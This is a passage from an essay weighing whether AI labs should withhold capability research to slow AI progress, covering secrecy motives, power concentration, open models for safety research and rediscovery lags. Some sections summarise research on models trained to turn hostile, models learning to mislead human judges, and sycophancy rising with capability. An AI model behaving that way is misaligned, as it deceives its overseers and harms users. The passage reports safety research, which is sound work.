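DeepMind researchers also said the company had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models and in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Fear of speeding up AI progress does not explain this well, because a paper showing that Google's model does worse than a rival's would embarrass the company but teach other developers little about how to build a better model.

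Safety information also came late. Google had publicly promised to report on its models' capabilities and risks, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that a simplified six-page version followed three weeks later. A company that wanted to give the world more time to prepare would have had good reason to publish the card before releasing the model.

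Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, and Ahmed both told Xu that AI companies are reluctant to publish for commercial reasons. Ahmed said that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Abdalla called the transformer paper a cautionary tale because Google had patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid the company for it.

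Most of this evidence suggests that labs keep most of their secrets for profit, which weakens the concentration objection in one respect. If so, they would go on keeping those secrets even if everyone rejected the acceleration argument, and the argument is responsible for only part of the concentration. An objector can reply that the argument makes all of the secrecy more respectable. An employee who wants to publish may give way more easily when a manager talks about protecting humanity rather than sales.

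### Signs of a company's motive

A company's explanation for withholding a training method is weak evidence of its motives, because it could give the same responsible-sounding explanation whether it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress or to protect a commercial advantage. Its other behaviour is better evidence.

| What to look at | Suggests worry about speed | Suggests commercial secrecy |
|---|---|---|
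| The lab's own use of the finding | It delays or limits use in its most capable models | It uses the finding at once |
| Other things it withholds | Little beyond methods that would help developers | Also unflattering results and reports on risk |
| Safety research and test results | It publishes them promptly | It publishes them late or not at all |
| Patents | It avoids them, because a patent describes the invention in public | It seeks them where it expects to be paid |

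The best sign of whether a lab is withholding a finding to gain time is whether it uses the finding itself, because not using it means giving up an advantage. A lab that puts a cheaper training method straight into its next frontier model while keeping it secret is slowing only its rivals. The lab might answer that a careful company has to stay in front so that it can study the most advanced systems and influence how others behave. That may be a good argument about who should lead, but it doesn't show that the lab is trying to gain time.

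By this test, Anthropic did better when it delayed the release of its first Claude model, presumably giving up early sales, than DeepMind did in the 2025 episodes. DeepMind's six-month wait on strategic papers could fit either motive, but holding back unflattering results fits only the commercial one.

Outsiders can't check whether a lab's secret method works, and they usually can't see whether the lab is using it either. Employees know, and independent evaluators with enough access might too. A lab that wanted people to believe it was keeping the method secret out of caution could let such evaluators confirm that it had also left the method out of its own largest training runs.

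### Whether publication would spread power

The most serious difficulty for the objection is that publishing an idea doesn't distribute the computing power needed to use it. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that even very open AI systems do little by themselves to reduce large companies' dominance of the industry, because those companies control the computing power and much of the data. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites their work when it warns that a company can look more transparent than it is by releasing code and weights while withholding the training data. It also reports that institutions without specialised hardware are effectively excluded from frontier research.

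A rough calculation suggests that publishing everything at once would help universities but leave a large gap between them and the labs. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's image-recognition models in 2021 were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones, which they used as a stand-in for the difference in computing power. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result sixfold a year, a university group that learns each method six months late needs about 2.4 times as much computing power as a lab. Secrecy would have to keep the group almost two years behind to set it back as much as the 29-fold gap does. The delay would have to be about three years at the lowest estimate of progress, threefold a year, and about ten months at the highest, 60-fold a year.

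A published method can make much more difference between companies that already have plenty of computing power. If Google had kept the transformer to itself, OpenAI would have had to rediscover the idea or build its GPT models on something else. Publication probably helped turn a field that Google might have dominated into one with several strong competitors. This is good evidence for the objectors' claim that openness spreads power, but most of that power went to other well-funded companies rather than to universities or the public. Publication also produced the close competition that Bostrom feared would leave careful developers no time for precautions.

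Small groups may gain more from finished weights than from new training methods, since they can adapt a model without paying to train one. They can also use open methods to achieve a lot on problems that large companies neglect. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* cites Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds language tools for African languages. A lab could help groups like this by releasing an older model while keeping its newest training method secret.

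More computing power is the obvious remedy for researchers who want to compete at the frontier. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson recommended public computing resources, public datasets, and money to keep good researchers in universities. Canada already had a national computing service for academics, but it could meet only a fifth of the demand for the chips most used in AI. A defender of restraint could answer much of the complaint about concentration by supporting such measures, without publishing any capability findings. However, researchers with more computing power would also make more discoveries. Konwinski hopes that his commons will produce breakthrough designs for AI systems, and someone who worries about the speed of AI progress might oppose it for that reason.

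### Whether fewer labs could more easily slow down

Some concentration might be useful to people who want AI to advance more slowly. An agreement to slow down works only if all the leading developers keep it, which should be easier for a small group than a large one. Suppose each developer has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, whatever the others do. Three developers would then all keep an agreement 73 percent of the time, but ten would do so only 35 percent of the time. Developers in a small group can also watch one another more closely. On this view, publishing a method does harm by increasing the number of companies that would have to agree.

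The calculation assumes that secrecy leaves each developer as trustworthy as before, which is doubtful. When labs hide their methods, they can't easily tell whether a rival has stopped, and each has reason to suspect the others of secret work. A large secret advantage also makes it more tempting to break the agreement. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Xu that secret AI research, like published research, can speed up the development of dangerous models.

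The leading developers are also in more than one country. According to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, American and Chinese models have repeatedly traded the lead since early 2025. If American labs stopped publishing, they might become more dominant at home, but an agreement would still have to include Chinese companies and probably both governments.

A few companies that could jointly slow AI development could also jointly raise prices or keep newcomers out, and the public would have to trust them to use this power only for safety. Withholding findings may not even be needed to keep the group small. If a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, few organisations can afford one even when every method is public. That cost limits how much publication could spread power, but it also means the leading developers would probably be few enough to negotiate with one another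 even if they published everything.

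## Whether safety research depends on open publication

People who want AI to advance more slowly usually want the extra time for safety research. But many safety researchers work at universities and nonprofits that can't afford to train large models, so they rely heavily on what others publish. If labs withhold findings to gain time, these researchers may get less done in that time. Objectors conclude that withholding findings would slow the safety research it is meant to help.

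If publication helps safety research enough, the world could be better prepared for powerful AI even if it came sooner, and the lost-time premise would be false. A smaller benefit would still count against restraint under the balance premise. How much restraint would hinder safety research depends largely on what safety researchers use, because a lab could keep a cheaper training method secret and still publish everything those researchers need.

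### Looking inside models

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers, partly in the hope that people could one day tell whether it is hiding something. They record the activity inside a model as it processes a sentence, change part of that activity, and see how the answer changes. To do this, they need the model's weights. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that such work is impossible on closed models, since they know of no company that gives outsiders access to a closed model's internal states.

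Researchers can study a finished model with only its weights. To find out how it came to work as it does, they also need the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Ideally they would also have several training runs that differ only in their random starting point, so they could tell general patterns from accidents of a single run.

The nonprofit EleutherAI released most of this in 2023 with Pythia, a family of 16 language models of various sizes. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), EleutherAI trained all the models on the same data in the same order and published the 825 gibibytes of text along with the training code and checkpoints. OLMo, from the nonprofit Ai2, is similarly open. Researchers can also use such material in their own experiments. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models develop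 during training, combined checkpoints from Pythia and OLMo 2 with new 31-million-parameter models trained on Pythia's data in its original shuffled order.

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. These are small networks that split the activity inside a model into pieces that people can try to interpret. A university group would need a great deal of computing power to train so many itself.

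*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training, to examine whether different models acquire simple skills in the same order. It covers nine models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, all from open projects: three from Pythia, four from OLMo and two from LLM360. The study takes about 20 checkpoints from each model's first trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training, or roughly 180 in all. The two LLM360 models were trained on very different mixtures of data, one weighted towards code and the other towards ordinary language, so comparing them helps show how much the data matters. The final weights alone would have given researchers no record of how the models developed.

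The skills in that study are harmless, but researchers would need the same kind of record to find out when a model learns to deceive people. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most models come without checkpoints or repeated runs, and that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. A mechanism that researchers find in Pythia may therefore be missing from a commercial model.

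Interpretability researchers also need to see one another's methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different to compare directly. Labs benefit from this kind of correction too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from MIT, Harvard and EleutherAI.

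### Training models to misbehave

Some safety researchers train a model to have a dangerous fault so that they can study the fault and test remedies, much as medical researchers study a disease in mice. They need model weights they can retrain however they like, and data that produces the fault. They may also need a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without having learned to refuse harmful ones. A company that offers retraining through its own servers can block such experiments because the data looks like an attempt at misuse.

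Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) did work of this kind in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Earlier research had found that training on a narrow set of bad examples could turn a model hostile on unrelated subjects, but the open-weight example had 32 billion parameters and gave coherent answers only 67 percent of the time. Turner and Soligo's team retrained models from three open-weight families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The retrained models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40 percent of the time, and 99 percent of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough for a student to study on modest hardware.

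Researchers have made less use of the largest open models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 essay, argues that outside safety research benefits from open weights. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the full versions of V3 and R1, two large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and had mostly chosen models with 8 or 32 billion parameters. Others expected researchers to move to bigger models as the tools improved. By August 2026, according to Stanford HAI, anyone could download the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, though few outsiders have the hardware to retrain a model that size.

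The essay supports open weights in many cases, but says it would be bad to release weights that reveal an important new method that other leading developers don't already know.

The smaller models that researchers prefer may lack the behaviours that matter most. If a fault appears only in the most capable systems, outsiders can still demonstrate it by prompting a closed model, but they can't examine the model's internals to find the cause.

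### Teaching models to behave

Other safety researchers develop training methods that make models behave well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model trains to produce answers that the second scores highly. Outsiders who want to test or improve such a method need a description of each step, including how to collect the feedback. They also need an open-weight model to train, and either an existing set of feedback or the means to collect their own.

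*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) shows what researchers, most of them outside the large labs, could do with a published method. AI companies train their assistants to have a particular character, but academics had barely studied how this works. The team built a public version of this training using Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a model judges answers against written principles. They gave three open-weight models 11 characters, including caring, humorous and malevolent ones. These characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created by instructions alone or by adjusting the model's internal activity. The training had little or no effect on general ability. If Anthropic had kept Constitutional AI secret, the team would have had to invent a substitute first.

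None of these studies needed a lab's newest way of making training cheaper. Someone who favors restraint can therefore publish weights, data and alignment methods (methods for making models behave as people intend) and withhold capability findings, with little loss to safety research of this kind.

An objector can answer that every model in these studies uses the transformer, which was itself a published capability finding. James Landay of Stanford HAI points out that the transformer, its central mechanism (attention) and mixture-of-experts routing, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text, all came from research that others could examine and build on. If frontier labs switch to secret designs, outsiders may spend years learning to interpret a kind of model that those labs no longer use. This is the best argument that safety research needs capability findings too, but it applies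 mainly to findings that change how models work inside, and less to those such as a faster optimiser, which produces the same kind of model for less money.

### When publication gains more time than it costs

Suppose that publishing a finding brings powerful AI *c* months sooner and the knowledge of how to make it safe *s* months sooner. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in month *T* and that knowledge in month *R*, the gap is *R* − *T* months. Publication changes the gap to (*R* − *s*) − (*T* − *c*), which equals (*R* − *T*) − (*s* − *c*), so the gap shrinks only if *s* is greater than *c*.

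For example, suppose powerful AI would arrive 60 months from now and safety would be ready six months too late.

| | Powerful AI arrives | Safety is ready | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab withholds the finding | Month 60 | Month 66 | 6 months |
| Lab publishes, *c* = 1 and *s* = 3 | Month 59 | Month 63 | 4 months |
| Lab publishes, *c* = 3 and *s* = 1 | Month 57 | Month 65 | 8 months |

In the first case, publication brings powerful AI sooner but still leaves the world better prepared for it, so the lost-time premise is false for that finding. In the second case, publication also helps safety research, but the harm from AI arriving faster outweighs that benefit. An objector who shows only that publication helps safety research has therefore not shown that *s* is greater than *c*.

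Both numbers include only what publication adds. A lab's own safety staff can use a secret method without waiting for a paper, so *s* comes from researchers elsewhere. *c* excludes any speed-up that would have happened anyway because another lab was about to make the same discovery.

Safety readiness may depend on more than research. Suppose it also requires new laws and inspections, which, like the research, would be ready in month 66. Publishing the finding with *c* = 1 would make the research ready three months sooner, in month 63, but the laws and inspections would still not be ready until month 66. With AI arriving in month 59, the gap would grow from six months to seven. So *s* has to measure the time saved on whatever will be ready last. Someone who thinks governments are the slowest part has a good reason to discount even large benefits to research.

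Nobody seems to have measured *s* for any finding, but a rough calculation shows how it depends on how much the finding speeds up researchers outside the lab. Suppose these researchers do half of all safety research, and a published finding makes them 10 percent faster. The whole field then works 5 percent faster and finishes 66 months of work in about 63, so *s* is roughly 3. If the finding makes outsiders only 3 percent faster, *s* is about 1. The only difference between the two cases in the table could therefore be how useful outsiders find the paper, and there are no good measurements of that.

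Studies using Pythia show that open material supports real work, but not how much longer that work would have taken without it. The essay on open-weight models makes the bolder claim that releasing open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would probably do more good than harm. Its author guesses that such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly because of a small chance of a pandemic, but thinks that outside safety research and greater public awareness would reduce the risk of AI taking over, which the author puts at about 30 percent. This implies a very large benefit to safety, but the essay leaves the benefit largely unexplained and says it would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

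If a method halves the cost of training, *c* is two to eight months by the earlier estimates of how quickly methods improve, or less if a rival would soon have found the same method. In the example above, if *c* is two months, the finding would have to make outsiders at least 6 or 7 percent faster. That seems possible if the method lets them train twice as many models, but many outsiders study finished models and would gain much less.

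Pythia's release passes the test far more easily. Its largest model has 12 billion parameters and was well behind the frontier in 2023, so frontier labs probably learned very little from it about building better systems. When *c* is that close to zero, a modest benefit to safety research is enough to pass. The objection is therefore strong against withholding older models, checkpoints and data, but much weaker against withholding a cheaper way to train the next frontier model.

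### Safety findings that also speed up capability

Alignment methods are harder to judge, because the same paper can advance both safety and capability. RLHF is the best-known example. Safety researchers developed it to make models do what people want, which also makes them more useful and profitable. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* described OpenAI's 2022 work on the method as valuable even to people who cared only about capability. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF performed as well as a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it.

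Paul Christiano, who led some of the early research on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers had to try the simple method before they could work productively on harder problems. Once they had it running, they could study how it fails, for example when a model learns to mislead the people judging it. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also build on the same techniques.

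Christiano also made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and may have brought powerful AI a few days closer. He was judging his own work, and critics thought the figure was far too low. One argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability.

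Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. He thought it succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He was willing to accept that it had raised total investment in AI by 2 to 5 percent, and guessed that an increase of that size would bring powerful AI one or two weeks sooner.

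On that estimate, *c* is at most about half a month, even if ChatGPT's effect on investment was entirely due to RLHF. RLHF research would then need to have brought safety readiness forward by only a little over two weeks. That seems plausible because so much later safety research builds on RLHF, though Christiano didn't give a figure for *s*. Christiano acknowledged that the estimate leaves out other ways ChatGPT may have sped up AI.

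Christiano said, as part of his defence, that other people would have developed RLHF sooner or later because it was becoming so useful. Critics answered that, if so, safety researchers would also have had the method before long, and his early work had gained them little. An argument that others would soon have published the same thing lowers both *s* and *c*, so it can't show that *s* is greater than *c*.

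Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have given people a false picture of how capable AI was. Progress would have been slower for a while, then faster once people discovered what the models could do. He expects most effective safety research to happen when AI systems are much closer to being dangerous, because researchers will then be able to observe the real problems. If that is right, a month during that later period is worth more than a month now, and a delay that leads to a sudden rush later could leave safety research worse off. The simple comparison of *s* and *c* does not account for this because it treats all months alike.

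Progress on safety is also hard to measure separately from progress in capability, as *Safetywashing* warned. The study combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into a single score, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

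| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as a stand-in for human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, also used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
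| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of power-seeking and harm in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Willingness to disagree with the user | −66.8% |

For comparison, the tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The first five safety tests therefore correlate with general ability at least as strongly as the tests of ability usually correlate with one another.

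These correlations show that a developer can get a better safety score by building a more capable model, whether or not anyone has done any safety research. This makes it easy to overestimate *s*. For example, a cheaper training method would soon raise TruthfulQA scores, and someone might count that as a safety benefit when it only reflected faster AI progress. The correlations don't prove, however, that research on ethics or truthfulness speeds up capability.

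The last two rows give some support to the lost-time premise. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so progress in capability made that problem worse. Ordinary progress in the field would not reduce it, and publications by safety researchers who do reduce it are good candidates for a high *s* and a low *c*.

### Safety researchers who withhold their own work

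Some safety researchers take the acceleration argument seriously enough to keep their own findings private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI announced that it would keep most results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because doing so would help safety.

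MIRI's researchers were looking for a basic theory of how to build AI that people could reliably direct, and couldn't tell in advance who else might use it. If the theory turned out to be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and has never made a computer faster, MIRI would want to spread it as widely as possible. But it might instead be like probability theory, which researchers drew on to develop modern machine learning. Finding out could take years, so MIRI preferred to wait before publishing.

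MIRI also claimed that secrecy made its research better. Staff had been avoiding promising ideas because they would first have had to consider whether each one could speed up AI. They reported thinking more freely in closed sessions, where they knew that nothing would be shared outside. If so, secrecy would raise *s*, not lower it as the objection assumes. But the only evidence is the researchers' own impressions, and MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with outsiders working on the same problems. It also gave other reasons for the policy, such as the time it takes to explain half-formed ideas, so fear of acceleration accounts for only part of the secrecy.

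Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main secret project had "largely failed". The institute's director, Nate Soares, didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The project was extremely ambitious and might well have failed in public, so it would be unfair to blame secrecy for the failure. But outsiders who could have helped to identify the cause had nothing to examine, and anyone who tries a similar approach may repeat the same mistakes. Years later, people were still asking about MIRI's unpublished projects in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. A staff member replied that fear of speeding up AI explained the policy on research, but not why the institute had no full public list of its work and spending.

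The AI safety company Conjecture adopted more formal rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) divides projects into secret (restricted to named people), private (restricted to particular groups) and public. The policy targets acceleration hazard, and its examples of dangerous information are mostly code, techniques and theories that would let people train models faster. Staff may not even reveal that the company is using a published technique to speed up training, because that might draw attention to the technique.

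Conjecture justified such tight limits with a calculation. If each person has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all keep them is only 21 percent. If each person has a 99 percent chance, it rises to 74 percent.

The policy also acknowledges that keeping findings private has drawbacks. It describes 99 percent of ideas as "brain food", valuable only because other people can think about them, and says that asking many colleagues for advice helps a lot with alignment research. One reason for making the rules public was to encourage other organisations to adopt similar ones, so that they could trust each other with private findings. That might preserve some of the benefit of sharing, but only for people the group already trusts.

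The rules make secrecy much easier to start than to end. Any project that could conceivably lead to capability progress should begin as secret, and anyone can request secrecy. Before a private project becomes public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Some of the company's founders came from EleutherAI, which continued to work openly and released Pythia the following year.

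In 2023, two safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, looked for a middle course on publishing interpretability research. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a paper on a new network design called H3 helped start the discussion. H3's inventors had drawn on interpretability research into how transformers continue patterns from earlier in a text, and some people feared that safety work had sped up AI. The commenter didn't think H3 should change anyone's mind much.

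Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two capability papers that interpretability research had clearly inspired. This didn't reassure them, because they suspected the number was low only because interpretability wasn't yet good enough to help anyone. Better tools would probably raise both *s* and *c*. The most important findings would have by far the largest effects, so a researcher who had safely published five minor papers couldn't assume that a major one would be safe.

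*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* presents the same connection as an achievement. It says that close study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements" in models, and cites this as evidence that interpretability is useful. Someone worried about acceleration would count those improvements as part of *c*.

Under Hobbhahn and Chan's recommendations, researchers could publish routine work freely, such as another example of a known mechanism, but would show a fundamental discovery about how networks work to a few trusted people before deciding whether to share it more widely. This approach limits the damage to safety research, because most papers are routine. But it leaves the most valuable findings with small groups, and newcomers without connections would have no way to learn about them.

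Some safety researchers want much stricter limits on publication, arguing that capability researchers are more numerous and better funded, so almost any idea about AI will help them more than it helps safety researchers. Others reply that good capability ideas are rare and that a frontier lab will usually ignore an untested suggestion, since it already has far more ideas than it can try. On this view, *c* is close to zero for most papers by safety researchers, and the fear of publishing them does more harm than the papers could.

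*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay from 2023, makes the fullest case that individuals defeat their own purpose when they withhold their work to slow AI down. It doesn't oppose every attempt to slow AI, since a law would bind everyone and an agreement between the leading labs would at least bind the companies that signed it. When individuals withhold their work, everyone else carries on. People who worry about AI are a small part of the field but do much of the safety research, so holding back slows AI progress very little and could slow safety research a great deal. The people building the most advanced systems also can't use safety findings they never see.

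The essay quotes someone who took part in MIRI's secret research. The institute had avoided talking even to other safety researchers, in case a useful way of thinking spread through them to OpenAI. In hindsight, this person thought there was too little evidence for this fear and that MIRI should have shared more.

The essay calls the slowdown minor but doesn't estimate its size, and it tends to treat all withheld work alike. In a reply, another safety researcher defended deciding case by case. Suppose you have an idea that other people will certainly need to build powerful AI. You could wait until someone else publishes it, and only then publish the safety research that depends on it. Waiting would avoid bringing powerful AI any closer, and you could keep working on the safety problem in the meantime. But if nobody else published the idea for two years, everyone who could have helped with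 that problem would start two years late.

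## Whether withholding a finding slows AI at all

Withholding a finding can delay AI progress only until someone else finds it. AI labs often work on the same problems, their employees change jobs, and rivals get hints from each new product about how it works. Many objectors therefore reject the premise that publication speeds up AI progress. They think another lab will soon find whatever the first one withholds, so science loses something and AI progress is barely delayed.

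### The limit set by rediscovery

Suppose a lab invents a training method that its rivals would get anyway in four months, through their own research or a leak. If the lab withholds it, the rivals can still carry out the same plans four months later than if it had published, so they reach every later goal at most four months late. Publishing therefore speeds them up by at most the time until they would have rediscovered the method or got it through a leak.

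Withholding a finding usually delays powerful AI by much less time than the progress the finding represents, because rival labs keep working in the meantime. If methods improve sixfold a year, a method that halves the cost of training is worth four to five months of ordinary progress to a lab that would otherwise never have it. But if powerful AI is still years away, rivals will have the method long before then, whether or not the lab that found it publishes. Publishing gives them only four extra months of use, which brings powerful AI closer only if they get more research done in those months.

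Let *w* be the wait in months and *g* the proportion by which publishing would speed up the whole field's research during the wait. With the method, the field needs *w*/(1 + *g*) months to do the research that would otherwise take *w* months. After that, the field moves at the same pace whether or not the method was published, so publishing saves *w* − *w*/(1 + *g*) = *wg*/(1 + *g*) months.

Publishing a method that made the whole field 10 percent faster would save 4 × 0.1/1.1 months, or about 11 days, if the field would otherwise wait four months for it. But some labs might not use it, perhaps because it doesn't suit their hardware or they already have something as good. The lab that found it already has it, so it gains nothing from publication. If the labs that stood to gain did half of the field's research, the field would speed up by 5 percent, and publishing would save about six days.

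| Speed-up in research at labs that gain the method | Time saved if they do all of the field's research | Time saved if they do half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11 days | 6 days |
| 50 percent | 41 days | 24 days |
| 100 percent | 61 days | 41 days |

These figures assume that the rivals are certain to have the method in four months. If there is instead a 20 percent chance that they would need three years, the average wait is 10.4 months, and the average saving in the table's first case rises from 11 days to 29. Publication would also matter more if powerful AI might arrive during the wait, because without publication the rivals would not have the method in time.

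How long withholding a finding delays other labs depends partly on whether those that discover it themselves publish it. The delay ends for everyone once one rival publishes the method, but if they all keep silent, each has to find it for itself, and the slowest may take years. The objection is therefore stronger against one lab withholding findings alone than against all the leading labs doing so.

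### GPT-2 and o1

In August 2019, six months after OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own version of the same size. They followed OpenAI's paper, rebuilt the dataset from links shared on Reddit, and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, half what Howard had guessed a copy would cost.

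MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought such copies had made OpenAI's caution pointless. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said a staged release was not very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

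Gokaslan and Cohen showed that two people could rebuild withheld weights in six months, but they had a published description to work from. Their result is therefore little evidence of how long a withheld method would stay secret.

OpenAI's o1 is a better test. The model works through a problem at length before it answers, and OpenAI released a preview on September 12, 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. It didn't publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

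The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, on January 20, 2025, with its weights and a paper describing the method. The release came 130 days after o1's preview, and Raschka (2026) calculated the same lag from test scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* DeepSeek had shown an early version in November, ten weeks after the preview. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar method within days of R1's release.

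The secret recipe for o1 was important. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic released, before the later stages of training o1 was no better at predicting text than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. But o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's combined index of ability, and GPT-4o scored only 127. Rivals without the recipe needed about four months to achieve something similar.

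Two details make the case less favourable to the objectors. Reuters had reported on a forerunner of o1, called Q*, in November 2023. OpenAI may therefore have had the central idea for ten months before showing what the idea could do, and rivals caught up only after that demonstration. This fits Howard's view that the demonstration may matter most. DeepSeek's paper also described two failed approaches, which DeepSeek might not have tried if OpenAI had published.

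Unlike DeepSeek, which could work out a recipe of its own, most university groups needed someone to publish one. Four days after R1 came out, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced that his team had reproduced the central effect in a small model playing a number game, for less than $30.

### The gap between open and closed models

Open models are months behind closed ones, but they should be years behind if labs could keep valuable methods secret for that long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have reached each level an average of four months after the best closed ones. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as having widened slightly since October 2025.

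Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure from different data. It compared the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long each task takes a person. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, which puts open models about 4.4 months behind at the closed models' rate of improvement. Mozilla also calculated that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This projection is hard to reconcile with the widening gap that Epoch AI found. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and it describes its calculation as simplified.

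Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the test and the date. By Raschka's count, the leading open model on December 3, 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed at a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking skills, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be fitting their models to the public tests, so the smaller estimates probably understate the lag.

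None of these figures directly measures how long a method stays secret. A rival may find the method quickly but need months to train a model with it, and another closed lab may have found it even earlier. In both cases the gap overstates how long the method stayed secret. The gap can also understate it, because a follower can train its model on a closed model's answers and match its abilities without learning how it was made. The estimates also leave out models that labs haven't released. 机器之心 reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored higher than Fable 5.2, which was still its best public model in December.

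Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things that its rivals don't. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Whatever the company's motive, this suggests that some findings haven't yet spread, because Anthropic would gain little by hiding what every other lab already knew.

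Overall, the evidence suggests that withholding a result delays well-funded competitors by several months if they badly want it and can see it is possible. It doesn't show that competitors find every secret that quickly, because nobody outside a lab can count the methods it has kept hidden.

### Economic studies of secrecy

Objectors often claim that openness drives progress, as Dietterich and Zhang did. Four studies by economists support this claim. Each compares research that lost or gained access to some body of knowledge with similar research whose access didn't change.

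Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), studied how restricting access to human gene data affected later work on those genes. The company Celera sequenced some genes before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. Firms had to pay Celera to use its data commercially, and academics could consult the data but not pass it on. These restrictions ended for each gene once the public project sequenced it, and all the genes were public by 2003. Williams compared about 1,700 of Celera's genes with others that had been public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later scientific research and product development by 20 to 30 percent, and the gap persisted years after the data became free.

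Of the four examples, Celera's is the closest to a single lab's secret, because a rival rediscovered everything within about two years and the restrictions still had an effect. Suppose a withheld training method slowed the whole field by 20 to 30 percent, as much as Celera's restrictions slowed work on its genes. After four months, the field would be 24 to 37 days behind. One method would rarely matter that much to every lab, so this is more of an upper bound than an estimate.

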